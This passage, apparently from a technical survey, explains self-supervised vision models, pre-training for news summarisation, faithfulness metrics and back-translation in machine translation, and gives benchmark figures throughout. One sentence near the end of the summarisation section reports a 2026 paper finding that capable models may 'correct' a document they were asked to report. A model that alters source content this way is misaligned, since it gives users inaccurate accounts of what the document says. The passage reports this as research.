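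The model has 6.7 billion parameters, six times as many as DINOv2, and trained for a million steps of 4,096 pictures each. Its training combines DINO's matching of crops with a form of masked prediction, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. Siméoni and colleagues then used the large model to train smaller ones with 21 million to 840 million parameters, and the largest of these performs almost as well as the original.

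Long training caused a problem that had already appeared in DINOv2. Accuracy on whole pictures kept rising, but after about 200,000 steps the model got worse at segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category such as road or tree. For the largest model, the segmentation score eventually fell below its early level. The vectors of individual patches had become more like the vector for the whole picture. A patch on a dog's back, which should resemble other patches of the dog, also came to resemble unrelated background patches.

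Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier copy of the model from before the decline. It compares every patch in a picture with every other patch and requires the current model to reproduce the earlier pattern of similarities:

loss = ‖X_S·X_Sᵀ − X_G·X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current model's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the earlier copy's vectors. Multiplying either matrix by its transpose gives the similarities between all pairs of patches. The vectors can change as long as two patches of the dog stay similar to each other and different from the grass.

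Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after the first million training steps, and segmentation improved within another 10,000. On ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, the score rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the earlier copy received images at twice the resolution, which made its patch vectors smoother. The linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

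### Who leads on which tasks

Siméoni and colleagues compared the finished model with the strongest caption-trained ones, with all the networks frozen. The segmentation score in this table is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the area covered by either.

| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
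| ObjectNet, deliberately difficult photographs (accuracy) | 66.4 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Plant and animal species (accuracy) | 86.1 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Finding pictures of the same Oxford landmark (precision) | 58.2 | 60.7 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
| Segmentation on ADE20K (overlap) | 49.5 | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Estimating indoor depth (error, lower is better) | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |

The caption-trained models keep a small lead on ordinary classification, but DINOv3 is far ahead on tasks where the position of things matters. Captions may explain both results. "A dog on a beach" names the main object but omits where the dog ends and the sand begins, so a network can match the caption without learning the dog's outline.

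For object detection, Siméoni and colleagues used labelled boxes to train a detector with 100 million parameters on top of the frozen model. It scored 66.1 on COCO, the standard test. The previous best was 66.0, from a version of Perception Encoder that its developers had adapted to spatial tasks and then fine-tuned in full. That difference is negligible, but the new detector led by 66.4 to 64.0 on drawings and other unusual versions of the same objects. A larger segmentation system built on the frozen model tied the ADE20K record of 63.0. The frozen model's advantage here is mostly practical, because one pass through it can serve several tasks.

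Models trained with captions from the start are still much better at matching pictures with descriptions. Siméoni and colleagues used captions to train a text network to match one of the smaller DINOv3 models. Given a description, the combined system picked the right picture first 45.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for SigLIP 2 and 57.1% for Perception Encoder. But it was better at marking the region that a word refers to, scoring 24.7 on ADE20K, compared with 10.8 for SigLIP 2 and 17.6 for Perception Encoder.

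### The same images, with and without captions

All of these comparisons involve models that differ in training data as well as method. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, removed the difference in data by training both kinds of model on the same 2 billion web images. The CLIP models also received the captions, while the others, called Web-DINO, used DINOv2's method on the images alone. They then connected each frozen vision network to the same language model, trained the combination to answer questions about pictures, and averaged its scores on 16 tests.

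CLIP did better than Web-DINO at smaller sizes but stopped improving at around 3 billion parameters. Web-DINO kept improving up to 7 billion, the largest size tried, and was ahead on average from 5 billion. Its improvement with size depended on varied data. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO on ImageNet's pictures instead, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

CLIP's clearest advantage was on questions about charts, documents and text in pictures. To find out whether this required captions, Fan and colleagues used another model to pick out images that contained text. They then trained 2-billion-parameter models on the selection, repeating images so that each model still processed 2 billion examples:

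| Model and images | Average score | Charts and text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, the 50.3% that contain any text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, the 1.3% that show charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 |

Web-DINO, trained without captions on about 26 million well-chosen images, each repeated some 77 times, was better at reading charts than CLIP, trained on 2 billion images with captions. The comparison slightly favours Web-DINO, because CLIP was never trained on the selected images alone. Web-DINO's training also depended partly on language. The model that selected the images had learned from language, and the original 2 billion came from MetaCLIP, a collection of pictures chosen by their captions. Even so, the result suggests that much of the benefit people attributed to captions came from the choice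 of pictures.

Coming close to the best caption-trained models also took a very large network. With small pictures, the 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO averaged 55.2 on questions about pictures. A SigLIP 2 model with only about 400 million parameters averaged 56.3, although it had processed more than five times as many examples. At higher resolutions, SigLIP 2 led by 62.0 to 59.9. Web-DINO was also weak on fine detail, scoring 42.7 on the ADE20K segmentation test in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, below the much smaller DINOv2. A good average on questions about pictures therefore doesn't guarantee good segmentation.

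### Edges, factories and satellites

Random masking hides mostly flat patches, which the network can easily fill in from their surroundings. In July 2026 Fu and colleagues at the robotics company Robbyant released LingBot-Vision, which addresses this problem. Its teacher predicts where the edges in a picture lie, and training always hides the patches that contain them.

In a small trial, hiding the difficult patches did not by itself improve depth accuracy, which was 81.2% on one measure, compared with 81.4% for random masking. It rose to 84.4% when the student model also had to predict the position and direction of the hidden edges.

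The full model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 161 million images, about a tenth as many as DINOv3. Its error in estimating indoor depth was 0.296, slightly lower than DINOv3's 0.309, but it scored lower on ADE20K (53.5 against 55.9). On ImageNet it scored 86.3%, below DINOv3's 87.9% and SigLIP 2's 87.3%. DINOv3 is ahead of SigLIP 2 here, whereas SigLIP 2 led in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison. The two teams used different image sizes and test settings, so a lead of less than a point on ImageNet is probably weak evidence of which kind of training is better.

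Most practical users have small networks and unusual pictures. Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, a study from the tyre maker Michelin and Université Clermont Auvergne, tested whether such users should switch to DINOv3. They compared two copies of a small network, one pre-trained on ImageNet's labels and the other trained to imitate the large DINOv3 model. The scores measure different tasks, but higher is always better:

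| Pictures | ImageNet labels, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on steel | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Defects on rubber rings | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft from above | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

DINOv3 gave no clear benefit when the network stayed frozen, and a gain of one to two points after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. On X-rays, the older supervised network was better whether frozen or fine-tuned. Each result comes from a single training run, and the rubber-ring test has only 39 pictures, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The drop from 21.3 to 7.9 on X-rays is harder to dismiss, and suggests that this small network's frozen features don't carry over to pictures so unlike those on the web.

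Gharbage and colleagues recommend pre-training on industrial images instead. Siméoni and colleagues had already tried the equivalent with satellite pictures, training a second 7-billion-parameter model on 493 million of them. Its average error in estimating the height of trees across France was 2.02 metres, compared with 2.17 for the model trained on web pictures. But the web model was slightly better at outlining things such as cashew plantations and solar panels in aerial and satellite pictures, with an average score of 75.9 against 75.0.

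## How do summarisers learn from documents that have no summaries?

A label in summarisation is a whole written summary, rather than the word or two used in image recognition. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid freelance writers $4 for each summary of a news article. At that rate, a training set of 300,000 summaries would cost $1.2 million. Researchers therefore collected summaries that news websites had already published, and looked for ways to learn from the much larger supply of articles without summaries.

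### Two collections of news

CNN/DailyMail contains about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Its summaries, three or four sentences long, are the bullet points that both websites print beside their articles. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article opens with a one-sentence summary, usually written by the article's author. They removed that sentence from the article and used it as the summary, so a system must reduce an average of 431 words to 23.

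An extractive summariser copies sentences from the article, while an abstractive one writes its own. Copying works well on CNN/DailyMail because journalists put the main news at the top. An article's first three sentences get a ROUGE-1 score of 40.4 (F1, on a scale of 0 to 100). *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) set a record for abstractive systems on this dataset with a score of 39.5.

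On XSum, the first remaining sentence scores only 16.3. Even a program that looks up the reference summary and picks the closest sentence in the article scores 29.8. About 83% of the word pairs in XSum's summaries don't occur in the article, compared with about 54% for CNN/DailyMail.

### Attaching a decoder to BERT

BERT can't easily write a summary because it fills gaps whose number and position are fixed in advance, and it fills each one independently of the others, as in the "New Angeles" example. Summarisers usually combine an encoder, which reads the document, with a decoder, which writes the summary. To produce each new token, the decoder attends to the tokens it has already written and to the encoder's vectors for the document.

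Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, turned BERT into a summariser called BertSum. They put a special marker before every sentence of the article, so BERT computes a vector for each one. The extractive version scores these vectors and copies the three highest-scoring sentences, skipping any that shares three consecutive words with a sentence it has already chosen. The abstractive version adds a six-layer decoder with random starting weights.

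Training the encoder and decoder together was awkward because the encoder, BERT, had already learned from 3.3 billion words, while the decoder was untrained. Liu and Lapata gave each its own learning-rate schedule, with BERT's base rate one fiftieth of the decoder's, so that BERT changed slowly while the decoder learned.

A similar abstractive network without BERT's pre-training had a ROUGE-1 score of 29.4 on XSum, against 38.8 for BertSum. On CNN/DailyMail, the gap was only 1.5 points (40.2 against 41.7). The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pre-training, since the network without it had half as many encoder layers. Still, unlabelled text seems to have helped far more on XSum, where copying from the article was no use. BertSum's extractive version did best on CNN/DailyMail, with 43.3. It took fewer of its sentences from the top of the article than an extractive network without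 pre-training.

### Practising reading and writing together

BertSum's decoder still learned to write entirely from labelled pairs. In 2019 several teams found ways to pre-train both halves on plain text.

In *MASS*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2019) hid a continuous stretch covering about half of each sentence. The encoder reads the remaining half and the decoder writes the missing stretch. The decoder doesn't receive the visible words directly, so it has to rely on the encoder's output for information about them. The task is the same as BERT's when the hidden stretch is a single word, and the same as GPT-1's when it is the whole sentence.

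Song and colleagues used MASS for translation and also tested it on writing headlines for news articles. With 10,000 labelled pairs, pre-training added more than ten ROUGE points, and with 100,000 it added about five. With all 3.8 million pairs, MASS scored 19.7 on ROUGE-2. Pre-training the encoder and decoder separately, the encoder by BERT's method and the decoder by next-word prediction, gave a score of 18.5.

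Facebook's BART is trained to repair damaged text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) replaced stretches of text, averaging three tokens, with one mask symbol each, whatever their length. "The river damaged the bridge on Monday" might become "The river ___ on Monday". The network has to predict how many words are missing as well as which ones, and its decoder writes out the whole passage. In the final version they also shuffled the sentences.

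To compare pre-training tasks fairly, Lewis and colleagues trained networks of similar size for a million steps each on the same books and Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them on summaries. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 6 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Pre-training task | Perplexity on XSum | Perplexity on CNN/DailyMail |
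|---|---|---|
| Masked words, as in BERT | 7.87 | 7.06 |
| Next word, as in GPT-1 | 7.00 | 6.56 |
| Hidden half, as in MASS | 6.80 | 6.19 |
| BART, filling gaps | 6.61 | 5.83 |
| BART, filling gaps and reordering sentences | 6.62 | 5.41 |
| BART, reordering sentences only | 10.93 | 7.89 |

BERT's task prepares a network less well for summarising than plain next-word prediction does, although it is much better for answering questions about a passage. Training a network only to reorder sentences prepares it poorly.

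### PEGASUS and the missing sentences

PEGASUS, from Google and Imperial College London, practises on something closer to a summary. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed the most important sentences from a document and trained the network to write them from what was left. Nobody had marked the important sentences, so a program scored each one by its ROUGE-1 overlap with the rest of the document. A made-up document of five sentences and 24 words shows how this works:

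| Sentence | Words shared with the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain fell on Monday. | on, Monday | 0.17 |
| The river rose two metres. | the, river | 0.17 |
| On Monday the river damaged the bridge. | on, Monday, the, river, the, bridge | 0.50 |
| Engineers closed the bridge. | the, bridge | 0.17 |
| Nobody was hurt. | none | 0 |

Six of the seven words in the sentence about the damaged bridge also appear in the other four sentences, for a precision of 0.86. They match six of the 17 words in those sentences, for a recall of 0.35. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is 0.50. PEGASUS would replace this sentence with a marker and learn to write it from the other four.

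A sentence and the rest of its document always add up to the same number of words, so the score simplifies to twice the number of shared words divided by the length of the document. This makes the rule crude, because it favours long sentences, which tend to share more words, and counts "the" as much as "bridge".

Choosing sentences this way turned out to matter little. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried the alternatives on a network with 223 million parameters, removing about 30% of the sentences each time:

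| Pre-training | XSum (ROUGE-2) | CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Masked words on web pages | 14.5 | 17.3 |
| Opening sentences of web pages | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Random sentences of web pages | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Important sentences of web pages | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| Important sentences of news articles | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Any kind of pre-training gave most of the gain, and training the model to write whole sentences added a further point or two over BERT's task. Choosing important sentences instead of random ones added 0.4 points on XSum and nothing on CNN/DailyMail. Pre-training on news instead of web pages added 1.9 points on XSum and 0.4 on CNN/DailyMail. It lowered the score by a point on WikiHow, a dataset of how-to instructions, so the benefit depends on how well the text matches the task.

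### The records of 2019

The final PEGASUS model has 568 million parameters. Its developers trained one version on 350 million web pages and another on 1.5 billion news and news-like articles.

| System | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | XSum, ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences (three for CNN/DailyMail, one for XSum) | 40.4 | 17.6 | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| See and colleagues' system | 39.5 | 17.3 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
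| BertSum (abstractive) | 42.1 | 19.6 | 38.8 | 16.5 |
| MASS | 42.1 | 19.5 | 39.8 | 17.2 |
| BART | 44.2 | 21.3 | 45.1 | 22.3 |
| PEGASUS, web pages | 43.9 | 21.2 | 45.2 | 22.1 |
| PEGASUS, news | 44.2 | 21.5 | 47.2 | 24.6 |

BART beat BertSum by about six points on XSum, though it had also trained on the 160GB of text that Facebook used for RoBERTa, many times more than BERT had. PEGASUS then raised the XSum record by two points. On CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS only matched BART, and Google's much larger T5 had a slightly higher ROUGE-2 score of 21.6.

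PEGASUS's lead on XSum seems to come from training on news articles. When trained on web pages, it scored about the same as BART, which had also trained for 500,000 steps with about 8,000 texts per step. Using news also raises the risk that the training data contains the test summaries. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of XSum's test summaries overlapped heavily with the web pages, and that removing those examples changed the scores by no more than 1%. But they ran this check on the web pages, while the record came from a news collection covering 2013 to 2019, which could easily include BBC articles from XSum's test set.

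### A hundred summaries instead of 200,000

To find out how few labels PEGASUS needs, its developers fine-tuned the news version on small samples:

| Summaries for fine-tuning | XSum, ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 39.1 | 16.4 | 40.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.6 | 18.2 | 41.7 | 19.4 |
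| All | 47.2 | 24.6 | 44.2 | 21.5 |

With 100 example summaries, PEGASUS matched the score on XSum that BertSum had reached with 204,000. With 1,000, it beat the previous best results on six of the twelve datasets its developers tried, including patents, emails and US congressional bills. The jump on XSum between 10 and 100 examples suggests that the network could already write and was mostly learning what a BBC opening sentence looks like. On CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS with 100 examples did only as well as copying the first three sentences of each article. The developers also used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, so the true number of labelled examples was higher. Oliver and colleagues had made the same complaint about semi-supervised experiments in vision.

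OpenAI had already tried summarising without labelled summaries, by giving GPT-2 an article followed by "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and letting it continue the text. Sebastian Ruder called this one of several "clever tricks" in his newsletter issue *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*. It probably works because people on the internet write "TL;DR" before summaries of their own long posts, so GPT-2's training text accidentally included some labelled summaries. GPT-2's ROUGE-2 score on CNN/DailyMail was only 8.3, compared with 13.3 for PEGASUS without fine-tuning and 17.6 for using the article's first three sentences as the summary.

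### Bad references and invented facts

Human raters seemed to confirm the records. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave PEGASUS's summaries 3.0 on XSum, the same as the reference summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, they gave PEGASUS 3.6 and the references 3.1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues concluded that PEGASUS had reached human performance, but the ratings could equally mean that the references were poor.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues later asked raters whether each summary was faithful, meaning supported by the article. Raters judged the reference summaries faithful 84% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 37% of the time on XSum. A likely cause of the lower figure is that Narayan and colleagues used the opening sentences of BBC articles as XSum's summaries, and these can contain a name, an age or a place that the rest of the article never repeats.

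A network fine-tuned on such pairs learns to add plausible details. Lewis and colleagues found that BART's summary of an article about coral reefs credited the work to "a study in the journal Science", although the article did not mention where the work had appeared. In *FEQA* (2020), human annotators found that two older systems trained on XSum made errors of this sort in more than half their sentences, and that BertSum made them in fewer.

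PEGASUS's pre-training might also encourage it to invent details. In the example above, the word "damaged" appears only in the removed sentence, so the network has to guess it. But raters judged its summaries faithful 97% of the time after fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail and 57% after fine-tuning on XSum. The pre-training was the same, so XSum's summaries are probably the main cause of the invented details.

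ROUGE can't detect these errors because it doesn't compare the summary with the article. A system that invents the right sort of detail may even score higher. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) compared the precision version of ROUGE with a detailed human count of errors and found correlations of only 0.06 to 0.22. ROUGE also gives no credit for paraphrase, so *Newsroom* (2018) added human ratings, in which no system beat the article's opening sentences. Most papers had relied on ROUGE for nearly 20 years, but *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that conclusions about such measures from older datasets don't necessarily hold for newer ones.

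### People preferred the lower scores

GPT-3 made the problem obvious. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared GPT-3 with two other systems. BRIO was fine-tuned for summarisation and had the best ROUGE scores on both datasets at the time. T0 was fine-tuned on many tasks, including summarising these two datasets. The researchers used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and simply asked it to summarise each article in one or three sentences. They collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC to avoid any that might have been in GPT-3's training data.

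Readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and BRIO's for 36%. For the BBC articles, they preferred GPT-3's 57% of the time, T0's 30% and BRIO's 20% (ties were possible). On the XSum test articles, however, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-L score of 20.6 and BRIO 41.0. BRIO had learned to imitate the reference summaries, and ROUGE measures how closely a summary's wording matches them.

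Readers often disagreed about individual articles, and all three chose GPT-3's summary for less than 30% of them. GPT-3's BBC summaries were also longer, at 28 words against 20. But the experiment favoured BRIO in one respect, because about 30% of its BBC summaries were so bad that Goyal and colleagues replaced them with better attempts.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues asked what made the difference, and compared ten language models. Relevance in this table is on a scale of 1 to 5:

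| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail, faithful | Relevance | XSum, faithful | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest | 76% | 3.50 | 80% | 3.52 |
| GPT-3, largest, with five example summaries | 99% | 4.34 | 69% | 4.03 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, smallest | 88% | 4.26 | 81% | 3.87 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, largest | 99% | 4.60 | 97% | 4.28 |
| Same, with five example summaries | 98% | 4.49 | 77% | 4.33 |
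| PEGASUS | 97% | 4.38 | 57% | 3.85 |
| References | 84% | 3.94 | 37% | 3.00 |

They credit instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many tasks worded as requests. Raters found summaries from the smallest tuned model, with about 350 million parameters, more relevant than those from the untuned model with 175 billion. The untuned model often wrote something other than the requested summary.

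Instruction tuning uses labels, in the form of example answers or people's ratings of a model's answers, so labelled data deserves some of the credit for these results. But with five examples in its prompt, the untuned model did about as well as PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail. It had evidently learned a good deal about summarising from plain text, but needed examples of what was wanted. Five examples from XSum, however, lowered the largest tuned model's faithfulness from 97% to 77%. OpenAI had not published the details of the tuning, so Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues couldn't tell whether good summaries, human ratings or the variety of tasks mattered most.

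Summaries by freelance writers provided a better human standard. Judges preferred them and the largest tuned model's summaries equally often, although the model copied much longer stretches of the article. The judges hardly agreed, which suggests the choice had become a matter of taste. The freelancers' summaries also made ROUGE somewhat more useful. On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores had tended to be less faithful, but they tended to be more faithful when the freelancers' summaries were the references.

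### Checking a summary against its source

Researchers now tend to compare a summary with the document itself. *Faithful by Design* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 clinical trials for three audiences. A small encoder then estimated the probability that the trial record supported each sentence of the 1,800 summaries. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5. This is the entailment task from GLUE, and the encoder is a version of DeBERTa, a descendant of BERT.

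Such checkers make mistakes too. Goyal and colleagues tried several, and most scored GPT-3 below PEGASUS for accuracy on CNN articles, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in GPT-3's summaries. Some of the checkers were trained using reference summaries as examples of correct ones, so they may have picked up the references' faults. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no checker can't distinguish a mild paraphrase from a complete fabrication.

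According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), CNN/DailyMail and XSum remain in use, often with human judgments of faithfulness attached. *Thomson* (2026) uses them to test whether a model can tell if an article supports a summary it did not write. The test has 400 questions from CNN/DailyMail and 1,250 from XSum, where heavier paraphrasing makes matching words a weaker clue that the article supports the summary.

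A model from 2022 had already matched paid writers at summarising short news articles, and models have become much stronger since. Their improvement at this task is hard to measure because ROUGE can't rank them and judges disagree about style. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues suspected that summarising single news articles was reaching its limits as a test. More capable models may also fail in a new way, by correcting a document they were asked to report. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes this to alignment training, the stage meant to make models helpful and honest. One of the paper's prompts tells the model to report only what the document states, without judging whether it is true.

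## How do translation systems use text that has no translation?

A translation system learns from sentences that people have translated, so the label on each example is a whole sentence in another language. Researchers call these pairs of sentences parallel text, and call text without translations monolingual text. In 2015, for example, the organisers of WMT, a yearly contest in which teams translate the same test documents, supplied 4.2 million pairs of English and German sentences, but 160 million German sentences without translations.

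To translate English into German, a system must understand the English and write good German. It can learn only the second skill from German text that has no translation, such as a newspaper article. The most successful way to use such text is back-translation, in which a machine translates the German into English to create the missing half of each training pair.

### One sentence through back-translation

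Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, showed how to do this with neural networks. To improve a system that translates from English to German, a developer takes these steps:

1. Train a second system on the same parallel text in the opposite direction, from German to English.
2. Take a German sentence from a newspaper, such as "Der Fluss hat die Brücke beschädigt" ("The river has damaged the bridge").
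3. Let the second system translate it. The result might be "The river has the bridge damaged", which keeps the German word order.
4. Add the pair to the parallel text, with the machine's English as the input and the newspaper's German as the correct answer.

The English-to-German system then trains on both kinds of pair with the usual loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x̂), summed over the words of the German sentence

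Here y is the real German sentence and x̂ is the machine's English. The real text must be on the output side because training pushes the network to reproduce the output text. Clumsy English in the input does little harm, since the network is still trained to produce a correct German sentence, and the human-translated pairs also give it normal English to train on. If the developer trained the network to turn real English into a machine's German, it would learn to reproduce the machine's mistakes.

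Training with 3.6 million back-translated sentences raised the BLEU score for English to German from 22.8 to 25.7. Back-translation also raised the German-to-English score from 26.7 to 30.4. Pairing the German sentences with an empty input, which trained the network only to produce German, added just 0.4 points to the English-to-German score. The quality of the machine-translated English made little difference. When Sennrich and colleagues improved the German-to-English system that produced it from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU, the final English-to-German score rose only from 26.0 to 26.6.

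Back-translation can help even without new text. For Turkish to English, with only 320,000 parallel pairs, back-translating new English text added 2.7 points on average, while back-translating the English half of the existing pairs added 1.7. More than half of the benefit on this small dataset therefore seems to have come from training on the same English sentences with varied Turkish inputs, a form of data augmentation.

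### From 3.6 million sentences to 226 million

Researchers at Facebook took the method much further in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). They started with 5.2 million parallel pairs and compared several ways of producing the English. A translation system gives a probability to every possible next word, and the usual procedure, beam search, looks for the most probable sentence. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability. The researchers also tried damaging the beam-search output by deleting a tenth of the words, blanking out another tenth and shuffling words over short distances.

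The table gives results with 24 million back-translated sentences. Perplexity here measures how poorly a simple language model trained on human text predicts the English.

| Source of the English | Perplexity of the English | Average BLEU into German |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel text only | 75 | 31.0 |
| Beam search | 72 | 31.8 |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest words | 87 | 32.9 |
| Sampling from all words | 500 | 33.5 |
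| Beam search with added noise | 2,824 | 33.4 |

The translation systems trained on the worst English performed best. Some sampled sentences were plainly wrong, such as one that began with "Mr President" when the German original mentioned no president. According to the researchers, beam search always chooses the most ordinary phrasing, so its sentences are too regular. The network can soon predict the German from them easily and has little left to learn. Sampled and noisy sentences make the German harder to predict and expose the network to a wider range of wording.

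Sampling only works if the reverse system is reasonably good. When the parallel data was cut to just 80,000 pairs, the reverse system scored 13.5 BLEU, and beam search worked better than sampling because the system's output was already poor enough without extra randomness.

"Understanding Back-Translation at Scale" set a record of 35.0 BLEU on the WMT'14 English–German test by back-translating all 226 million German sentences in its collection, about 5.8 billion tokens. The best earlier system trained on public data had scored 29.2, and DeepL, a commercial service with its own high-quality parallel text, had scored 33.3. The record-setting network scored 30.9 with parallel text alone and 34.5 with the first 24 million back-translated sentences, so using more than nine times as much monolingual text added only about half a point.

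In one experiment, the researchers trained a system on 640,000 sentence pairs and then added the other 4.5 million, with either the human translations or machine-made English. The machine-made version brought 83% of the improvement that the human translations did on news, and 67% on a mixture of text types. Adding German news articles with machine-made English gave slightly better results on the news test than adding the machine-made version of the parallel text, which was mostly parliamentary debates and web pages. The choice of monolingual text can therefore make up for some of the lack of human translations.

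### Facebook's 2019 entry

Facebook used this method to win the human evaluation for English to German at WMT in 2018. In 2019 it entered both directions for English–German and English–Russian. *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission* (Ng, Yee and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger network, with 27.7 million English–German sentence pairs and 521 million German sentences to back-translate. According to Facebook AI, training for English to German used roughly 10 billion words, including more than twice as much monolingual text as the year before.

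The entry's main novelty was its way of choosing among translations. The system wrote 50 candidates for each sentence and ranked them by

ln P(y | x) + λ₁ ln P(x | y) + λ₂ ln P(y)

where x is the original sentence and y a candidate. The forward score, P(y | x), comes from the translation system itself. The backward score comes from the system for the opposite direction, and measures how easily it could recover the original from the candidate. The fluency score, P(y), comes from a language model trained on monolingual text. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are whatever works best on earlier test sets.

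Suppose the original says that the river damaged the bridge on Monday, and one candidate leaves out "on Monday". Its three scores might be −4, −12 and −8. The backward score is low because nothing in the candidate indicates Monday. A slightly stiffer but complete candidate might get −5, −6 and −10. With both weights at 0.5, the totals are −14 and −13, so the system chooses the complete translation, although it would have chosen the other one on the forward score alone.

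Ng and colleagues list the BLEU score after each improvement, on the 2018 test:

| System | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel text only | 45.4 | 45.3 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Cleaner text, larger network | 46.3 | 46.2 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| With back-translation | 46.7 | 48.8 | 37.3 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuned on news | 47.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
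| Several networks combined | 49.3 | 49.6 | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| Candidates ranked by three scores | 50.6 | 51.1 | 39.5 | 40.2 |

The new entry scored 4.5 points higher than Facebook's 2018 entry, which had scored 46.1 on this test for English to German. Little of that improvement can be due to the extra monolingual text. A single network trained only on parallel text already scored 46.3, slightly more than the 2018 entry, which had combined six networks trained with back-translation. Back-translation then added only 0.4 points, although it added 2.5 on the 2017 test. It helped most for Russian, which Ng and colleagues think is because the English–Russian parallel text was of lower quality. Ranking the candidates added between 0.9 and 1.5 points, and some of that gain also came from monolingual text, through the fluency score.

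### Did it beat human translators?

Human judges ranked Facebook's system first in all four translation directions. For English to German, they rated it significantly above the human translation, and Facebook AI announced that its system had outperformed human translators. The system and the human translation had the same raw average, 90.3 out of 100, and the system's lead appeared only after the organisers adjusted for how strict each judge was.

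Microsoft had already announced "human parity" for Chinese to English in 2018. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) examines a statistical definition of parity, which a machine meets if its scores show no statistically significant difference from those of human translations. This standard is generous because a small or careless evaluation is less likely to find a difference. Critics soon rejected Microsoft's claims because part of the test text was itself translated and the judges, who were not translators, saw isolated sentences.

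WMT's organisers had fixed some of this by 2019, but two thirds of the judgements still came from crowd workers, who tend to overlook subtle errors. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) repeated the comparison on the first 20 documents of each test. Evaluators could read the whole source document and compared the human and machine translations side by side.

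- **English to German:** Professional translators preferred the human version 36.9% of the time and Facebook's 34.9%. Non-translators leaned the other way, with 36.7% and 42.3%. Neither difference was significant, so Toral accepts parity but not superiority.
- **English to Russian:** The organisers had found a tie. Translators preferred the human version by 42.3% to 34.4%, and non-translators agreed with them.
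- **German to English:** The organisers had found a tie here too, but their judges compared each translation with a human reference instead of the German original. Facebook's output happened to resemble that reference much more closely than the competing human translation did. When two translators worked from the German, they preferred that human translation by 46% to 34% and by 57% to 35%.

Even the remaining claim is based on the judgments of two translators. Excluding ties, they chose the human version in 222 of 432 cases, or 51%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be 47% or 56%.

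### Gains on text that was already a translation

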